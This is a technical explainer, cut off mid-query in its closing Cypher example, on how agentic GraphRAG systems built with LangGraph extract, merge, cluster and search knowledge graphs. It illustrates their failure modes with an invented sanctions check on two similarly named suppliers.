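# Agentic AI systems built from GraphRAG, task decomposition and LangGraph: how they work and where they fail

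## What these systems consist of

An agentic GraphRAG system answers questions or carries out tasks by combining a large language model with a graph of entities, such as companies and contracts, and the relations between them. The system looks up evidence in the graph and splits the task into several calls to the model. A software library, often LangGraph, runs those calls in order and keeps track of the results. Developers have built such systems for company registers and contract archives, where an answer often depends on how several records connect. Some systems only give information, while others can also act, for instance by stopping a payment, and a mistake then does more harm than a wrong answer would.

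### An invented case

The companies and events in this example are invented. A buyer at a manufacturing firm asks which suppliers a sanctioned company controls, and which of their contracts renew within 90 days. The system can place payment holds, which stop the firm from paying a supplier until somebody lifts them. Cedar Group, which has been under sanctions since 1 March 2026, owns 60% of Birch Holding. Birch Holding owns all of Alder Parts GmbH, one of the firm's suppliers. The firm also buys from Alder Parts Ltd, which is unrelated to the other three companies. Both suppliers appear on invoices as "Alder Parts".

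If control means holding more than half of the shares, directly or through another company, then Cedar controls Alder Parts GmbH, because its indirect stake is 60% of 100%. The right answer is therefore Alder Parts GmbH and its contract, which renews within the 90 days. A system can fail the buyer by missing the chain of ownership or by stopping payments to Alder Parts Ltd, an uninvolved firm with nearly the same name.

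### The parts, in the order in which a question meets them

A large language model (LLM) produces text from text, and without outside help it can draw only on what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), lists the consequences. The model's knowledge may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and it does not include a client's own files. Further training on the missing material requires access to the model's weights, which the makers of closed models do not give, and it can damage the model's existing abilities. A model without evidence is also apt to invent an answer. Given only the buyer's question, it would have no list of suppliers to work from, and possibly no record of a sanction imposed in March 2026.

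Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches text from an outside collection and gives it to the model before it answers. In vector RAG, software first turns every passage into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks for this purpose, each 100 words long. A second encoder turns the question x into a vector q(x). The chance that the retriever assigns to a passage z then grows with the product of the two vectors:

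p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

where d(z) is the passage's vector. The best few passages, five or ten during training, go to the model along with the question. Whoever runs such a system can update its knowledge by replacing the collection, with no retraining.

Retrieval does not guarantee that the answer comes from the retrieved passages, though. On one set of test questions, when no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still gave it 11.8% of the time, because the model had learned the fact in training. Such answers are a bonus in a trivia test, but they are a problem in a sanctions check because nobody can trace them to a document.

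Vector RAG works well when the answer sits in a few passages. The buyer's question is multi-hop, meaning that its answer requires joining facts from two or more places. Cedar's stake in Birch may be in an annual report, Birch's ownership of the GmbH in a register extract, the sanction in an official list and the renewal date in a contract. The question names none of these companies, so a search based on similarity of meaning has little to match. Contracts also share so much standard wording that a vector search can return a clause from the wrong agreement, according to Bratanič's *Agentic GraphRAG for commercial contracts*, a worked example from the graph-database vendor Neo4j.

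A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by typed relations, for example "Birch Holding owns Alder Parts GmbH". Software can then follow these relations from a supplier to its ultimate owner. GraphRAG is any RAG that retrieves entities, relations, paths or summaries from a graph. Often a model extracts the relations from documents, so they may be wrong. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh et al., 2024), the Microsoft Research paper behind Microsoft GraphRAG, illustrates the extraction with a short text about NeoChip, a chipmaker that Quantum Systems acquired in 2016 and that later went public. In the extracted relation, Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until it went public, but the text does not report that Quantum Systems sold its shares. The difference hardly matters for a list of themes in the news, but it could change the result of an ownership check.

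*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) describes a real system close to the buyer's case. The researchers turned about seven million notices from the Swiss commercial gazette into a knowledge graph with more than five million entities and 4.7 million relations. The notices are in German, French or Italian, and the same company or person can appear under several spellings. On 60 hand-compiled questions, the best system without a graph had a mean correctness score of 0.26, and the complete graph system scored 0.83. The graph does not account for the whole difference, because the complete system also contained an agent that could review its results and search again, and answers were worse without that ability. The researchers have also not tried the design on another country's register. Still, a gap this large on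 questions about companies, dates and name variants is a good reason to consider a graph for the buyer's problem.

A plain RAG system does one lookup and writes its answer even if the lookup returns nothing useful. In an agent, the model chooses each next action based on earlier results. *LangGraph* (2024), the post in which the company LangChain released its library, describes an agent as a loop of two steps. First, the program calls the model, which either picks an action or gives the final reply. If the model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. The available actions are called tools, which are functions, such as a graph query or a payment hold, that the model can ask the program to run.

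The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model repeatedly wrote a thought, chose an action and read the resulting observation. Its only actions were to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page and finish. Yao, Zhao and colleagues compared this loop with the same model reasoning from memory. The loop scored higher on a fact-checking test (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly lower on multi-hop questions (27.4% against 29.4%). They sorted a sample of the wrong answers to the multi-hop questions by cause. Invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the failures from memory and none of the failures in the loop. Of the loop's errors, 47% were faults of reasoning, including repeating the same thought and action, and 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. The scores come from a 2022 model and are no guide to how current models perform,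 but the trade-off still matters because an agent that looks things up depends on what the lookup returns.

An agent does not need a knowledge graph, so the benchmark in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) can run the same loop with vector RAG and with GraphRAG to measure what each kind of retrieval contributes.

Task decomposition means splitting a task into smaller model calls or tool calls. The buyer's question can be split into finding each supplier's owners, comparing those owners with the sanctions list, and finding renewal dates. A program can make the split before it retrieves any evidence. Tang and colleagues point out that a poor split made this early still produces an answer, but a weaker one, with no sign of which step weakened it. *DocNavRAG* (2026) describes the alternative, in which the system plans subgoals and can revise them based on intermediate results.

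An orchestration framework is a library that controls which call runs next, carries data between calls and saves progress. LangChain's *LangGraph overview* describes LangGraph as a low-level framework that doesn't supply the prompts or the agent's design. Its main attraction is that developers can combine fixed, hand-coded steps with model-driven steps in one program. In the buyer's system, the comparison with the sanctions list could be a fixed step that always runs, while the model chooses which ownership record to open next. A LangGraph program keeps a state, which is a shared record that the steps read and update. It can save a copy of the state, called a checkpoint, and resume a run from there. It can also pause for a person's decision, which is called an interrupt. A run's trace is the record of its calls, retrieved evidence, decisions and actions.

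### Two unrelated graphs

The graph in GraphRAG holds evidence and is unrelated to the graph in LangGraph, which sets the order of work. The two are easy to confuse because specialists in both fields call the points "nodes" and the links "edges". Using "entity" and "relation" for GraphRAG, and "step" and "transition" for LangGraph, helps to distinguish them.

| | Knowledge graph | LangGraph program |
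|---|---|---|
| Holds | Evidence | The order of work |
| Points | Entities, such as Birch Holding | Steps, such as "find the owners" |
| Links | Relations, such as "owns" | Transitions, such as "after finding the owners, check the sanctions list" |
| Changes when | New documents arrive | A developer rewrites the program |

Bratanič's contract system combines a large knowledge graph with a small LangGraph program. The knowledge graph holds the parties, places and clauses of a public collection of more than 500 contracts. The LangGraph program has two working steps, one that calls the model and one that runs the tools.

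### Origins and loose names

RAG, published by Lewis and colleagues in May 2020, retrieved passages once for each question. ReAct, which followed in October 2022, let the model decide when to search and for what. LangChain's existing library for chaining model calls had no easy way to express loops, so the company announced LangGraph on 17 January 2024 to provide one. According to *Advancing the Physical Internet with GraphRAG* (2026), Microsoft GraphRAG was introduced in February 2024 and its code was released in July. The paper by Edge and colleagues appeared between those dates. In their method, a model writes community summaries, which are reports on groups of closely linked entities, so that the system can answer questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. LangGraph's stated emphasis has shifted a little since its launch, from loops in the announcement to control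 and durability in *Building LangGraph* (Campos, 2025).

Both "GraphRAG" and "agentic" are now used more broadly than they once were. The Physical Internet paper treats GraphRAG as a Microsoft technology, while Bratanič uses the name for any method that retrieves from a knowledge graph or reasons over it. The buyer's system is GraphRAG in his sense even if it contains no community summaries. *A-RAG* (2026) goes further and counts RAPTOR as GraphRAG, though RAPTOR arranges summaries of text in a tree. Tang and colleagues classify RAPTOR as a tree method, separate from graph methods.

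The term "agentic" is used even more loosely. LangChain's launch post describes an agent as essentially a model in a for-loop. Tang and colleagues classify systems by who decides the control flow, so they count a loop whose course the designer fixed in advance as a pipeline. Capozzi and Helbing's definition covers systems that pursue multi-step aims with planning, tool use, memory or feedback. Since any one of these features is enough, a fixed program with a memory would qualify. *A-RAG* applies a stricter test with three principles of autonomy, but finds that only its own design, among those it compares, satisfies all three, so the test is of little help in classifying other systems.

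### The graph-agentic boundary

*Building Trustworthy Graph-Agentic RAG for Social Good* (Bommireddy and Bommireddy, September 2026) offers a more usable test, with two conditions for calling a system graph-agentic. Entities, relations, paths or summaries from a graph must be material evidence for the answer, and something observed during the run must be able to change a later graph operation, retrieval, check, tool call or handover to another agent. This is a working definition from one survey, and the field has not agreed on it, but it classifies systems by what they do rather than by what they are called.

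Suppose the buyer's system composed its answer from text passages and drew the ownership network beside it as an illustration. The answer would be the same without the drawing, so the graph is not evidence and the system falls outside the boundary. A program that always ran the same three queries, for owners, sanctions and renewal dates, and had the model write up the results would use the graph as evidence. It would still fall outside because no result could change what it did next, though it may be the better program. On the Bommireddys' own reading, Microsoft GraphRAG uses summaries prepared in advance and is not an acting agent. Their example of adaptive graph exploration is Think-on-Graph, a method in which the model picks the next relation to follow based on what it has found so far.

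The survey is not quite consistent about what has to adapt. Its introduction requires adaptive control of at least one graph operation, but its later definition also accepts an adaptive check or tool call. A program with fixed graph queries, whose model then decides whether to request a payment hold, meets only the later definition. That definition is more useful for judging risk, because the hold is the part that can hurt a supplier. The test does not cover operating authority, meaning what a system may do by itself, which the survey treats as a separate choice.

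### The buyer's question in a correct run

The buyer's system falls inside the boundary. When nothing goes wrong, a run goes as follows.

1. The model splits the question into a search for owners, a sanctions check and a search for renewal dates. The program writes this plan into the state.
2. A graph query fetches the firm's suppliers. Alder Parts GmbH and Alder Parts Ltd come back as two entities with different registration numbers.
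3. The model requests the owners of each supplier, and a fixed step compares them with the sanctions list. Alder Parts GmbH belongs to Birch Holding, which is not on the list. The model therefore requests Birch's owners as well, and the graph returns Cedar Group, with 60% of the shares and a sanction dated 1 March 2026. Nothing connects Alder Parts Ltd with Cedar.
4. A query for the contracts of Alder Parts GmbH finds the one that renews within 90 days.
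5. The program looks for unpaid invoices. They bear only the name "Alder Parts", which fits two suppliers, so the model requests the supplier account behind each invoice and keeps those that belong to the GmbH.
6. The model writes the answer, with the source of each relation, and proposes a payment hold on Alder Parts GmbH. An interrupt stops the run until a person approves or refuses the hold.

The run changes course twice because of what it finds, at Birch Holding and at the invoices. The ownership chain alone would hardly justify an agent, because a single fixed query can follow such a chain to any length. An agent is somewhat easier to justify for the invoices, because nobody can list in advance all the names that will clash, though a careful designer might simply require the account lookup before every hold.

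The whole run depends on the second step, which works only if the graph already separates the two suppliers. In their experiments, Edge and colleagues treated two mentions as the same entity when the names matched exactly. A graph built that way from the invoices alone would have merged the two suppliers into one "Alder Parts" before the buyer asked anything.

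## Building the graph from documents

Microsoft GraphRAG does most of its work before anyone asks a question. A model reads the whole collection, lists the entities and relations it finds, and later writes summaries of them. Queries run against these stored results, so an early mistake recurs in every answer that uses it. In the buyer's case, the collection would consist of annual reports, register extracts, contracts, invoices and the sanctions list.

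### From text to a graph

The program first cuts each document into chunks. Edge and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens (words or parts of words), with an overlap of 100 tokens between neighbouring chunks. Longer chunks require fewer model calls, but the model overlooks more. On a sample from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions with their source texts, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from 600-token chunks as from 2,400-token ones.

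Cutting a document into chunks also separates words from their context. A contract may name Alder Parts GmbH on its first page and refer to "the Supplier" from then on, so the chunk with the renewal date may contain no company name. Microsoft's guide to the library's settings, *Default Configuration Mode (using YAML/JSON)*, describes a partial remedy, which is to copy details such as the document's title to the start of every chunk.

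The model then receives each chunk and a list of entity types. For every entity, it returns a name, a type and a description. For every pair of entities it identifies as clearly related, it returns a description of the relation and a score for its strength. Developers can add worked examples from their own field to the prompt, which Edge and colleagues recommend for specialised subjects such as law. But the default prompt has no instruction to return a relation type. "Birch Holding owns Alder Parts GmbH" is stored as a link with a descriptive sentence, so a program meant to follow only ownership links has to interpret the sentences. For the buyer's system, a developer would need to add relation types such as "owns" to the prompt and to the stored records.

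To catch missed entities, the program asks the model whether it found them all and forces a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is no, the program tells the model that it missed many entities and asks for the rest. Edge and colleagues report that this extra pass allows larger chunks without a drop in quality, but their evidence is a count of entity references, and a longer list can also contain more mistakes.

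The model can extract claims with a separate prompt. Claims are factual statements about entities, such as events. According to Microsoft's *Outputs*, which describes the library's output tables, a claim can have a start date, an end date, the supporting text and a status of true, false or suspected. Cedar Group's sanction of 1 March 2026 would fit this format well.

The same company usually turns up in many chunks. The program joins entities whose names match exactly, and a model condenses their descriptions into one. The program also joins repeated relations and gives each relation a weight. In the paper, the weight is the number of times the model found the relation, while in the library it is the sum of the model's strength scores. Neither version measures how likely the relation is to be true. A single register extract may be the best evidence of who owns Alder Parts GmbH, yet it would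 produce a relation with a low weight.

### Communities and their summaries

An algorithm called Leiden then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of entities with many relations among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. It looks for a division with high modularity, written Q. Modularity compares the weight of the relations inside communities with the weight one would expect if the same entities had formed their links at random:

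Q = Σ over communities c of [ L_c / m − (d_c / 2m)² ]

Here m is the total weight of all relations, L_c is the total weight of those inside community c, and d_c is the sum of each member's relation weights. A relation between two members of c therefore counts twice in d_c.

Suppose a graph has two groups of three companies. Each company has a relation to both others in its group, and one more relation joins the groups. If every weight is 1, then m is 7, and each group has an L_c of 3 and a d_c of 7. Treating each group as a community gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. Putting all six companies into one community gives Q = 0, so the algorithm selects two communities over one.

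Leiden moves entities between communities as long as a move raises modularity (Q). It then separates badly connected parts within each community, treats each resulting group as a single point, and repeats the process. The resulting division is good, but not always the best possible. Microsoft GraphRAG runs the algorithm again inside each community until nothing divides further, which produces a hierarchy of large and small communities. Modularity does not reflect what a relation means. A majority shareholding and a joint appearance at a trade fair count the same if their weights are equal, so Cedar Group may end up in a different community from the supplier it controls.

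A model summarises the smallest communities first. The program gives it descriptions, starting with relations between the best-connected entities, until the available space (8,000 tokens in the paper) is full. If the descriptions for a larger community don't fit, the program replaces some of them with summaries of its sub-communities. Obscure holding companies have few relations, so they are among the first to be left out when space runs short. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), who propose improvements to the method in *ReTAG*, also warn that broad communities can overflow and lose details.

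The summaries cite the records behind each statement, but the prompt limits each citation to five record numbers, followed by "+more". If a statement is based on forty contracts, a reader can't identify all forty from the summary alone.

Edge and colleagues ran the whole process on transcripts of a technology podcast, about 1 million tokens in 1,669 chunks. The resulting graph had 8,564 entities and 20,691 relations. Indexing took 281 minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model, so the time is only a rough guide. The top level of the hierarchy had 34 summaries and the lowest level they tested had 1,310. The top-level summaries totaled 2.6% of the length of the transcripts, which is short enough for a broad question about themes but omits much of the detail.

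### The current release and its defaults

Version 3.1.0 of Microsoft's *GraphRAG* was the newest release on Python's public package index in June 2026. On the package page, Microsoft presents the code as a demonstration without official support, warns that indexing can be expensive, and advises users to start small. Upgrading can overwrite the prompts, so a team that has adapted them to its own documents should save a copy first.

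Most of the defaults below come from a copy of the documentation that Mintlify hosted in April 2026. The chunk size comes from Mintlify's *indexing pipeline*. A team should check the values against the version it installs.

| Setting | Default | Effect on the buyer's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 1,200 tokens, 100 of them shared | Fewer calls than with 600 tokens, but probably more missed entities |
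| Entity types | Organisation, person, place, event | No contracts among the entities |
| Extra extraction passes | At most one | Some protection against missed entities |
| Claims | Off | No separate dates for sanctions or ownership |
| Clustering | Largest connected part of the graph only | No community summary for companies outside that part |
| Copy of the graph before merging | Not saved | Wrong merges are harder to undo |

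Microsoft turns claim extraction off by default because its prompts need adapting to each document collection. Clustering, by default, covers only the largest connected part of the graph, so one missed relation can leave several entities out of the community summaries. If the model misses the relation between Birch Holding and Alder Parts GmbH, for example, Cedar and Birch may have no remaining link to the firm's suppliers. They would then fall outside the largest connected part, and no community summary would mention them.

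### Cheaper and different indexes

Other designs save money by leaving out community summaries, model-written relations or both. LightRAG uses a model to extract entities and relations, but it builds no communities, so it needs no calls to summarise them. New material is also easier to add, according to *Under the Covers With LightRAG*, a post by the vendor Neo4j, though the post doesn't measure this advantage. HippoRAG 2 also keeps model-written relations and omits community summaries. It connects names with similar meanings and includes the passages in the graph, so a search can move between entities and text.

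Microsoft's *LazyGraphRAG* presents another design, intended for users who cannot afford the full index. It avoids the up-front cost by summarising nothing in advance. The model does its work when somebody asks a question, so the design saves the most on collections that people rarely consult.

FastGraphRAG is a cheaper indexing method in Microsoft's library. According to Microsoft, it uses ordinary language-processing software to pick out noun phrases as entities, and it relates any two that occur in the same chunk. This avoids the model calls otherwise needed to extract and describe entities and relationships. However, occurring in the same chunk is weak evidence of a meaningful relationship. If a trade report lists Cedar Group and Alder Parts Ltd as competitors, the graph will relate them just as it relates an owner and a subsidiary.

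The library also has a pruning function, which by default removes entities found only once and relations below the 40th percentile by weight. An ownership relation that appears in a single register extract could easily fall below that threshold. LinearRAG goes further than FastGraphRAG and extracts no relations between entities. Software links each entity to the sentences and passages that contain it, so building the graph requires no language model calls.

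KET-RAG is a compromise between full and minimal extraction. A model extracts relations from the most central chunks, typically 20% of them, while ordinary software extracts keywords from all chunks. The National University of Singapore's computing school reports that this cuts indexing costs more than tenfold compared with Microsoft GraphRAG. The buyer would have to be careful with this design, because a notice about an obscure holding company is unlikely to be among the central chunks in a collection full of contracts and invoices.

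The buyer's question is about a chain of ownership and some dates, so community summaries add little and are the obvious thing to leave out. Typed relations are a poor choice to cut, because the sanctions check follows them.

### Starting from an existing database

A firm rarely has to start from text alone. The buyer's firm probably keeps its supplier accounts, registration numbers, contract dates and invoices in a purchasing system. A program can turn each database row into an entity and each reference between tables into a relation, linking an invoice to a supplier account and the account to a registration number. This requires no interpretation by a model, and the relation types come from the design of the tables.

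Microsoft's library can also skip extraction. A developer can list which stages to run, and Microsoft recommends this for people who have already done part of the processing themselves. A developer who already has entities and relations can put them into the library's table format, then run only the clustering and summarising stages.

Importing carries over the database's errors, such as a supplier with two accounts or an outdated renewal date. The purchasing system is also unlikely to show who owns Birch Holding. The buyer's firm would therefore do best to import its suppliers, contracts and invoices, and use a model only for ownership documents. It can usually import sanctions lists too, since governments tend to publish them as structured data.

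### Missed relations and lost qualifications

A missed relation leaves no trace in the graph. If the model overlooks the sentence that names Birch Holding as the owner of Alder Parts GmbH, a search for Alder's owners returns nothing, just as it would if none of the documents named them. When a search comes back empty, the system should therefore answer "no owner on file" rather than "not controlled by a sanctioned company".

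Qualifying details tend to disappear as text is repeatedly rewritten. Edge and colleagues describe extraction as a form of summarising and accept that the text may not state a relation explicitly. A model then rewrites the wording when it condenses descriptions, again when it summarises a community, and perhaps again for each larger community. "Cedar Group owns 60% of Birch Holding" can become "Cedar Group is a shareholder in Birch Holding", which is still true but no longer shows who controls Birch. The graph should therefore store the percentage in a separate field.

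It also helps to separate what a document states from what the model inferred. In *graph schema*, an example published by the database vendor FalkorDB, each relation has a confidence of 1.0 if the text states it explicitly, 0.5 if the text implies it and 0.2 if the inference is weak. The record also gives the exact position of the supporting sentence. FalkorDB calls this confidence "weight", a name Microsoft uses for the strength of a link, so a team moving relations between the two systems could easily misread the numbers.

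Published figures on graph quality are often counts rather than error rates. In *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure a graph partly by how many entities and relations it has, and treat higher numbers as a sign of broader coverage and denser connections. But duplicates and invented relations also raise those numbers.

Entity and relation counts also vary a great deal between builds. Kim and colleagues rebuilt Edge and colleagues' index from nearly the same two collections, but with a different model, Llama 3.3. From the podcast they got 5,021 entities and 10,658 relations, 41% and 48% fewer than in the original. From the news articles they got 19% more entities and 81% more relations. These totals don't measure which graph is more accurate.

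For the same reason, an error rate from someone else's documents would be a poor guide for the buyer's firm. The firm can measure its own error rates by having a person list every ownership relation in a sample of its documents and comparing that list with the graph. The omission rate is the share of listed relations that are missing from the graph. The false extraction rate is the share of the graph's relations from those documents that the person cannot find in the text.

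### Two suppliers under one name

Exact string matching on the buyer's documents separates records of the same firm and combines records of different firms. The register extracts and contracts give full names, so Alder Parts GmbH and Alder Parts Ltd become separate entities. The invoices give only the name "Alder Parts", which becomes a third entity with the invoices of both firms. The GmbH's owner and its invoices are therefore attached to different entities.

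A developer who notices the gap may loosen the matching so that "Alder Parts" merges with Alder Parts GmbH. The graph then links Alder Parts Ltd's invoices to the GmbH, and money owed to Alder Parts Ltd could be put on hold. If the matching is even looser, all three entities merge, and Cedar Group appears to control an unrelated company.

Edge and colleagues argue that their method handles duplicate entities well, because duplicates usually land in the same community and a model then summarises them together. This is plausible when one company has two entries, since both tend to share owners and customers, so Leiden groups them. But the argument holds only for summaries, because a search that follows relations from one entry will still miss whatever is linked only to the other.

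The argument doesn't apply to false merges. By the time Leiden runs, the two suppliers are a single entity, and the algorithm cannot place one entity in two communities at the same level. The merged entity has relations to both firms' partners, so it also draws two unrelated groups closer together. The model that writes the summary receives one combined description, with nothing to indicate that it covers two companies.

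Matching is usually measured on pairs of records. Precision is the share of merged pairs that belong together, and recall is the share of pairs belonging together that the program merged. Suppose ten invoices carry the same name, six from one firm and four from another, and the program merges them all. That makes 45 pairs, of which 21 are correct. Recall is 100% but precision is only 47%, so reporting recall alone would hide the 24 incorrect pairs.

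A safer rule for the buyer's system is to merge two companies only if they have the same registration number in the same register. Companies with similar names but no number can remain as possible matches until somebody checks the supplier account. This will leave some duplicates, as the spelling variants in Capozzi and Helbing's Swiss notices suggest. Duplicates can hide a sanctioned owner, so they need checking too, but at least they don't assign one firm's invoices to another.

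It should also be possible to undo a merge. Microsoft's library keeps a list of the chunks where it found each entity, so a developer can go back to the text and separate the companies. This is easier with a copy of the graph from before the merge, which the library saves only if the developer turns that option on.

### Updates and deletions

Suppose Cedar Group sells its stake in Birch Holding and the firm adds the new register extract to its collection. Early versions of Microsoft's library had to rebuild the whole index to include it. Microsoft's *Moving to GraphRAG 1.0* describes a new update command that merges added material into the existing index. Adding a document does not remove old facts, so the graph can contain one sentence that names Cedar as the owner and another that reports the sale. The library's relation table has no dates to show which is current. Communities and their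 summaries are dated, but the date records when the library took in the material, not when a fact was true.

Outdated facts may be one reason graphs do badly on questions about recent events. Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which GraphRAG's accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions that needed up-to-date knowledge, though the figure doesn't show what caused the drop.

Deleting a document is harder than adding one because a model may already have blended its text with other sources. According to FalkorDB's documentation, one document's contribution cannot be removed from a finished description, so FalkorDB rebuilds the description from the remaining relations if they contain enough information and otherwise keeps the old one. A firm that deletes a contract for legal reasons could still find the contract's terms in the graph.

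To delete a document thoroughly, the program first removes its chunks. It then removes relations that have no other source and recalculates the weights of the rest. Next, it rebuilds the affected descriptions from the remaining text and has the model rewrite the summaries of the affected communities and of the larger communities that contain them. Each level of summaries therefore adds work to every correction, which is another reason for the buyer's firm to do without summaries.

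### What to store with each relation

Most of these errors are easier to find and fix if each relation has a few extra fields. Microsoft's default table includes only some of the fields the buyer's system needs.

| Field | What to record | In Microsoft's relation table |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | The document, the chunk and the position of the sentence | Chunk only |
| Validity dates | When the fact began and ended, and when the system learned of it | No |
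| Extraction method | Database import, person or model, with the version of the model and prompt | No |
| Access label | Who may read the source | No |

The source passage lets the buyer check the sentence behind Cedar's 60% stake without searching an annual report. Validity dates let the system distinguish a payment to Alder Parts GmbH in February 2026 from one made after the sanction began on 1 March. If a prompt confused suppliers with their parent companies, the recorded extraction method can be used to find every relation that needs checking.

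When a model reuses text from a document, its output needs that document's access label. For example, a description based on a public register and a confidential contract needs the contract's label, because it could otherwise reveal the contract's terms to people who aren't allowed to open it.

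## Retrieving evidence from the graph

Only a small part of the graph is relevant to any one question, and the program has to find that part before the model can answer. The four common search methods differ in where they start and what they give the model, so each suits a different kind of question.

| Method | Where the search begins | What the model receives | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
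| Neighbourhood search | Entities that match names in the question | Nearby entities and relations | Who owns Alder Parts GmbH? |
| Global search | All community summaries at one level | Partial answers drawn from the summaries | What problems recur among our suppliers? |
| Personalised PageRank | Entities and passages that resemble the question | A ranked list of passages | Which documents might connect Alder Parts GmbH with a sanctioned company? |
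| Database query | A pattern of entities and relations | Exact matches | Which contracts renew within 90 days? |

### Neighbourhood search

The program matches names in the question with entities in the graph, by spelling or similarity of meaning. It then collects everything within a set number of relations of each match and passes it to the model. Birch Holding is one relation away from Alder Parts GmbH, and Cedar Group is two. A search from Alder limited to one relation would therefore end at Birch, and nothing in the result would suggest a further owner.

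Raising the distance limit makes the result grow quickly. If every entity has 20 relations, the search reaches 20 entities one relation away and up to 380 more two relations away. The program usually has to drop some of them to fit the prompt. If it keeps the best-connected ones, banks and large customers will crowd out an obscure holding company. Bommireddy and Bommireddy point out that such a bias can spoil the evidence even when the graph is correct. If a trace shows a result with exactly the maximum number of entries, the program may have dropped some.

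A wrong starting entity is harder to notice because every later lookup can be accurate. Suppose the buyer asks about the "Alder Parts" on an invoice. The search finds both suppliers, and the program takes the first, Alder Parts Ltd. That company has no connection with Cedar, so the buyer gets a clean result for the wrong company. The trace would show two candidates with different registration numbers, then a call that uses one of them, with no step for choosing between them. Capozzi and Helbing's Swiss system lists all the matches and asks the user which one to investigate. The buyer's system could look up the supplier account instead.

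### Global search

Microsoft GraphRAG's global search needs no starting entity. It works through the community summaries at one level of the hierarchy.

1. The program shuffles the summaries and divides them into batches of a fixed size. Edge and colleagues shuffle them so that the relevant ones don't all end up in one prompt, where the model might overlook some.
2. The model drafts a partial answer from each batch and scores it from 0 to 100 for how much it helps with the question.
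3. The program discards drafts that scored 0 and sorts the rest from highest to lowest. It adds them to a new prompt until the prompt is full.
4. The model writes the final answer from that prompt.

This method suits questions about a whole collection because it processes every summary at the chosen level. A narrow question therefore takes about as much computation as a broad one.

The method is a poor match for the buyer's question because the model processes each batch separately. One batch may include the facts that Cedar Group is under sanctions and owns Birch Holding, while another includes the fact that Birch owns Alder Parts GmbH. Nothing in the second batch connects Birch with sanctions, so the model may give the draft from that batch a 0. The program then discards the draft, which contains the link between Cedar and the supplier. In the trace, Birch's ownership of Alder would appear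 in the discarded draft or in the batch, but not in the final prompt. The scores are the model's estimates of usefulness, so a high score doesn't show that a draft is correct.

### Personalised PageRank

Imagine a walker who starts at an entity related to the question and follows a random relation at each move, but regularly jumps back to the start. Personalised PageRank scores each entity by the long-run probability of finding the walker there, as *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains. Entities score well if they are close to the start or if many routes lead to them. The program can calculate the scores by repeating one formula until they settle:

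p(t+1) = α · s + (1 − α) · W · p(t)

Here p(t) lists the scores after t rounds, s lists the starting scores, and α is the probability of jumping back. W divides each entity's score equally among its neighbours. HippoRAG 2 sets α to 0.5.

In a graph with only Alder Parts GmbH, Birch Holding and Cedar Group, the walker starts at Alder and can cross relations in both directions. In round 1, half of the score returns to Alder and the other half moves to Birch, Alder's only neighbour. In round 2, Alder again receives 0.5 from the jump back. Half of Alder's previous 0.5 moves to Birch, which receives 0.25. Half of Birch's previous 0.5 is split between Alder and Cedar, which receive 0.125 each.

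| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Parts GmbH | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.583 |
| Birch Holding | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Cedar Group | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.083 |

The answer depends on Cedar, but Cedar has the lowest score. If Birch also owned eight other firms with no further relations, Cedar's score would fall to 0.017, the same as each of those firms' scores, even though Cedar would still own 60% of Birch.

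The first version of the method, *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024), reduces the influence of common entities at the start of the walk. It divides each entity's starting score by the number of passages that mention the entity, so a rare company name counts for more than a common term. This doesn't help with an entity such as Birch, which the walker reaches only after the start.

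*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) introduced HippoRAG 2, which chooses its starting points differently. The first version extracted names from the question and matched them to entities. HippoRAG 2 compares the whole question with the relations in the graph, takes the five closest, and has a model remove any that are irrelevant. Up to five entities from the remaining relations become starting points. All passages are starting points too, but the program multiplies their scores by 0.05 so that they don't outweigh the entities. After the walk, the highest-scoring passages go to the model.

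The choice of starting points strongly affects retrieval. Across three sets of multi-hop questions, matching by name put 74.6% of the needed passages among the top five. Matching by relation raised this to 86.4%, even without the model's filter.

The filter can also do harm by removing every relation, in which case HippoRAG 2 skips the graph and returns the results of an ordinary vector search. If a trace shows an empty list after the filter, that run was vector RAG. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 questions for which the top five passages lacked some of the needed evidence, and the filter had left no relations in 18 of them. In 50, at least half of the starting entities appeared in the needed documents, but the walk still ranked the passages badly. One question asked who the grandmother of Philippe, Duke of Orléans, was. The search found Philippe's page but missed the other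 page it needed, and returned pages about other nobles, such as Philip III of Spain.

For the buyer, the same failure could rank Cedar's annual report twelfth when the model receives only the top five passages. The trace will show this only if the program also records passages below the cut-off. The method is better for finding documents to read than for deciding who controls whom. Even a good ranking wouldn't establish control, because the walker in this example is as likely to follow an "owns" link as a "competes with" link.

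### Database queries

Cypher is a language for querying graph databases such as Neo4j. A query describes a pattern, and the database returns everything that matches it. A model can write the query if its prompt lists the entity types, relation types and fields in the graph. The query below answers the buyer's question if each ownership relation has a source, validity dates and a share between 0 and 1.

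```cypher
MATCH path = (owner:Company)-[:OWNS*1..10]->(supplier:Supplier)
WHERE owner.sanctionedFrom <= $today
  AND all(r IN relationships(path)
          WHERE r.validFrom <= $today
            AND (r.validTo IS NULL OR r.validTo > $today))
WITH owner, supplier, path,
     reduce(stake = 1.0, r IN relationships(path) | stake * r.share) AS stake
WHERE stake > 0.5
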